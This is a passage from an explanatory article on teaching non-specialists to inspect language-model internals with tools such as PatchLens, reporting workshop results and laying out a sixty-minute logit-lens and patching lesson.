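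Mental labels might also affect how much people rely on a model, though the evidence is indirect. *The Decision to Verify* found that participants agreed more often with a warm chatbot, specifically when it was wrong. A friendly tone differs from a label on a diagram, but both can make a program seem more like a person. Researchers could test labels directly by showing two randomly assigned groups the same readout, labeled "the model's thoughts" for one group and "words this state makes more likely" for the other, then asking both to judge some of the model's answers.

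For now, the second label is the safer choice for a public page. A designer who prefers "workspace" should define it beside the readout. Lincroft and colleagues put their caveats there because they expect visitors to miss any placed elsewhere.

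## How to build a lesson around these tools

The workshop that led to PatchLens is the best-documented case of beginners reading a model's internal states in a classroom. Lincroft and colleagues ran it at a summer school for thirteen philosophy graduate students, none of whom had a background in machine learning research. The students followed a logit lens tutorial in a notebook, a page that mixes text with Python code, and then tried the method on a question of their own.

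Nine of the ten students who completed this part found something that looked interesting. One wanted to see how the model handles rhyme and wrote a prompt based on "roses are red". The model continued it with a common word that didn't rhyme. After a revision, the middle layers showed fragments that nearly rhymed, such as "uu" and "aroo", before the last layer produced a proper rhyme.

The students had more trouble with the software than with the method itself. Several asked for a simpler view than the heatmap, one that followed a single token at a time. Students had to read and chain Python functions even to answer simple questions. One student produced more graphs than they could look at.

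An unplanned discussion of why the model makes a prediction at every position took up much of the session, but one student called it "really, really helpful". Others doubted that the exercise was relevant to their questions, because the workshop used a base model, not an assistant that could "output bodies of text".

One student left "more aware of how confused I am". Such a drop in confidence doesn't mean the lesson failed, but the lesson shouldn't end there. Lincroft and colleagues concluded that a tool should also give learners a better explanation to replace the one they have lost.

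### The pilot and what changed

Lincroft and colleagues tested the first full version of PatchLens on ten philosophy students from a later year of the same summer school. After a short introduction from an instructor, the students had two hours with the tool and a worksheet. The nine who filled in the usability survey gave the tool a mean score of 51.9 out of 100, with individual scores from 32.5 to 75.

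| Problem in the pilot | Response |
|---|---|
| Students couldn't find their way without outside help | A walkthrough inside the tool introduces each control |
| The control for skipping layers was unclear | A short explanation appears beside it |
| An orange fill on the predicted token was unclear | The team removed it |
| Students forgot how the logit lens differs from patching | A longer tutorial, with explanations linked from each view |
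| Prompts that ended in a space gave misleading results | The program now cleans up spaces |
| The grid looked crowded | The final prediction stands out more, but the grid is as dense as before |

Two students lost confidence in the tool because of the problem with spaces, which a beginner has no way to guess. In most of these models, a word's token includes the space before it, so the model normally continues "in the city of" with " Paris". If the prompt already ends in a space, that token would add a second one, and the model may predict something odd instead.

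The version in the later trial scored about seven points higher, but the participants and setting were different, so the changes may not have caused the rise.

### School events and text cards

Kasner and Dušek took early versions of AnimatedLLM, which replays recorded runs, to events for high-school students, including their faculty's open day and the Czech AI Days. They report that feedback was generally positive and that the application helped ground their discussions with students. This is evidence that the tool is a useful aid for a talk, but they give no test results to show whether students learned from it.

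Each of its four views has one purpose, so a teacher can easily use one and ignore the rest.

The text cards that Cho and colleagues added to *Transformer Explainer* start by explaining that the model writes one token at a time, then follow the data through the model. Each card highlights the relevant part of the diagram in yellow, and a finger icon marks what to click. Visitors exploring freely can also click on a part to open its card. Before the cards were added, some people didn't know "what to look at first", but such complaints almost disappeared in the later trial. One participant used the cards to "track the progress from start to finish".

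### Rules for choosing prompts and giving help

These experiences suggest several rules for a lesson, although no study has tested any of them separately.

A teacher should test every prompt before the lesson, as Lincroft and colleagues did for the guided path of PatchLens. A learner may try only one prompt and won't be able to tell what went wrong if the result is muddled. Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that learning from one clear example can make it harder to apply the idea elsewhere, so they let learners enter their own prompts at every stage.

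The prompt should lead to one predictable token, because each cell in a grid shows single tokens. A teacher has to test this on the model itself because, as the rhyme experiment shows, the continuation that seems obvious to a person may not be the one the model gives the highest probability.

The limits of a result belong beside it, where learners will connect them with what is on the screen. Lincroft and colleagues admit that PatchLens only partly does this. Clay Tech's *I Built An App To Show How LLMs Actually Work* (2026) describes a page for students that uses a prepared table of probabilities instead of a model, with a permanent notice at the bottom calling it a simplified demo. That notice accurately describes the page as a whole, but a similar one under a PatchLens grid wouldn't explain what a particular cell can show.

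Hints should appear only when a learner asks for them, and each should be more specific than the last. In PatchLens, a teacher can write a first hint about what to look at, a second that gives the row or column, and a last one that loads a working set-up. Learners who don't need help can then work out the answer themselves, and those who are stuck can get as much help as they need.

Finally, the lesson should use questions that learners can adapt by substituting their own content. Twelve of the 32 PatchLens users in the trial wrote factual prompts, such as "the capital of australia is", modelled on the landmark examples. Fourteen made their own arithmetic patterns after seeing one. Learners will therefore largely explore variations on the types of question the teacher chooses.

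### A sixty-minute lesson

This lesson draws on these sources but is untested, and the timings are estimates. It needs no programming and uses PatchLens with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with two learners to a computer.

| Minutes | Prompt | What learners should see |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | "The weather today is", then "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | Many different guesses for the weather, but "Paris" from almost everyone and from the model |
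| 10–25 | "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | "Paris" in the last cell, and "France" at the top of the list for "Tower" at layer 20 |
| 25–40 | The same prompt as the source, "The Colosseum is in the city of" as the target | The target's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris" |
| 40–52 | "The Brandenburg Gate is in the city of" as the source, "The Kremlin is in the city of" as the target | "Berlin", "Moscow" or something else |
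| 52–60 | In a chat assistant: "Which city is the Colosseum in?", then "Why did you give that answer?" | A correct answer and a sensible explanation |

Lincroft and colleagues report results for the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, but the teacher has to check the others. Screenshots of the first three activities are a useful backup if the server is slow or unavailable.

### Guessing the next token

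Learners first write down one word to follow "The weather today is", and the teacher counts the answers on the board. The counts give the class a rough picture of a probability distribution before anyone opens a computer. This exercise borrows from Clay Tech's page, where students start by guessing the next word of a sentence about the weather.

They then do the same with the Eiffel Tower prompt and compare their answers with the model's. Many will assume that the model looked up the answer. The teacher can explain that the model did not search for anything and would have produced a wrong answer in the same way.

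Denying that the model stores facts would be wrong, because a model that completes this prompt correctly must hold the information in its weights in some form. Yet the quiz from the PatchLens trial marks an answer about "stored facts and rules" as wrong, which a learner could reasonably dispute.

Learners can also see that the model generates its reply one token at a time by adding "Paris" to the prompt and running it again, which gives them one more token. This corrects the common belief that the model composes the whole reply before displaying it.

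### Reading the grid

The teacher starts with the last cell of the last row, then reads that row from left to right, warning students that some early cells will contain unrelated words.

Learners are likely to read the rows above as mistakes or as earlier drafts of the answer. To help with this, the teacher can cover the prompt with a sheet of paper and uncover it one word at a time, asking for a guess after each. After "The Eiffel", most people will say "Tower". The model also makes a prediction at that point, but the program doesn't use it. This deserves a full five minutes, given how much of the workshop it took up.

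Next, learners click on "Tower" at layer 20 and see "France" at the top of the list. Some will say that the model is thinking about France. The teacher can offer a more careful description: "This state is closest to these words, but we don't yet know whether the model uses them."

### Testing the guess

Before anyone drags a cell, each pair writes down what they expect to happen. They then drag the layer-20 state at "Tower" onto "um" in the Colosseum prompt, and the answer changes to "Paris".

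Some learners will conclude that they have found where the model stores the fact, or that the model now believes the Colosseum is in Paris. Running the Colosseum prompt again without the patch brings back "Rome", which shows that the patch changed only one run. The teacher then writes on the board only what the result supports: "For these two prompts, copying this state was enough to change the answer."

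As a quick control, learners predict what will happen if they copy the state at "The" instead. That state is identical in both prompts, so copying it can't change the answer.

### A pair that may fail

The teacher checks beforehand that the new prompts give "Berlin" and "Moscow" without the patch, but doesn't promise that the patch will work. This departs from the practice of showing beginners only examples with a known result. The teacher waits until now to do this because learners who have already seen a patch succeed are less likely to be put off by a failure. If every example worked, they might expect any patch to change the answer.

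Learners copy the state at the last token of "Brandenburg Gate" onto the last token of "Kremlin". If the answer is still "Moscow", most will think they did something wrong. They should first check that both prompts give the expected answers without any copying, then look for the blue cell that marks the copied state. If it is there, the copy worked, and this state at this layer was not enough to change the answer.

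To look for a pattern, each pair can then try a different layer and write the answer on the board. Twelve pairs can test twelve layers at one position in a few minutes, which is a small version of a researcher's sweep. Late layers may well fail, because the model may already have copied the information it needs from the landmark's name to later positions. Pairs who finish early can try landmarks of their own.

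### Back to the chat assistant

Lincroft and colleagues think the return to an ordinary assistant is harder to design than the introduction to the tool, and their study didn't test it. In this lesson, learners ask an assistant about the Colosseum and then ask why it gave that answer. The explanation will probably sound convincing, and learners may take it for a report of the steps they just saw in the grid.

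The teacher can point out that the assistant generated its explanation one token at a time, like any other reply, and did not read it from a record of its internal states. The explanation may still be accurate, but its fluency doesn't show that it is. Any reasoning the assistant wrote out before answering was also generated text, although the answer could depend on that reasoning because it was part of the input.

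The teacher should also remind learners that the assistant's application, unlike PatchLens, may have added text to their question. The teacher could close by asking learners how they would check the answer if they didn't already know it.

### With a second hour

A lesson could use *Transformer Explainer* to show the parts of the model that PatchLens leaves out. Lincroft and colleagues suggest testing whether people understand the grid better if they learn about the architecture first, but nobody has tested this yet.

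A lesson could also spend more time on what a grid can prove. Northeastern University's *Week 1* contains an exercise for a similar tool that also needs no code. Students give a model three French words with their Chinese translations, then a fourth word, "nuage" ("cloud"), without a translation. Earlier research found that the middle layers often show English words during this kind of translation, although neither language is English.

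Students then have to design experiments to separate three explanations: the model works through English internally, the final scoring step favours English, or the result comes from how the model splits text into tokens. If "cloud" appears, a scoring bias could explain why the word is English rather than French, but not why it has the right meaning. The grid still can't show whether the model uses the English word to reach the Chinese one.

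The exercise comes from a course for graduate students, many of them programmers. The course teaches patching in the fifth week, four weeks after the logit lens (Northeastern University, 2026), which gives students time to practise doubting what the lens shows. In a single lesson, it is better to include a patch so that learners can test at least one of their guesses.

The same course uses puns for a lighter exercise. Learners run "I used to be a banker, but I lost" and note the model's prediction, which might be "my" (as in "my job") or "everything". They then put two other puns in front of it, such as "I used to be a train conductor, but I switched tracks", and look for the layer where "interest" first appears. Learners can also try the exercise with any other pun that ends in a single word.
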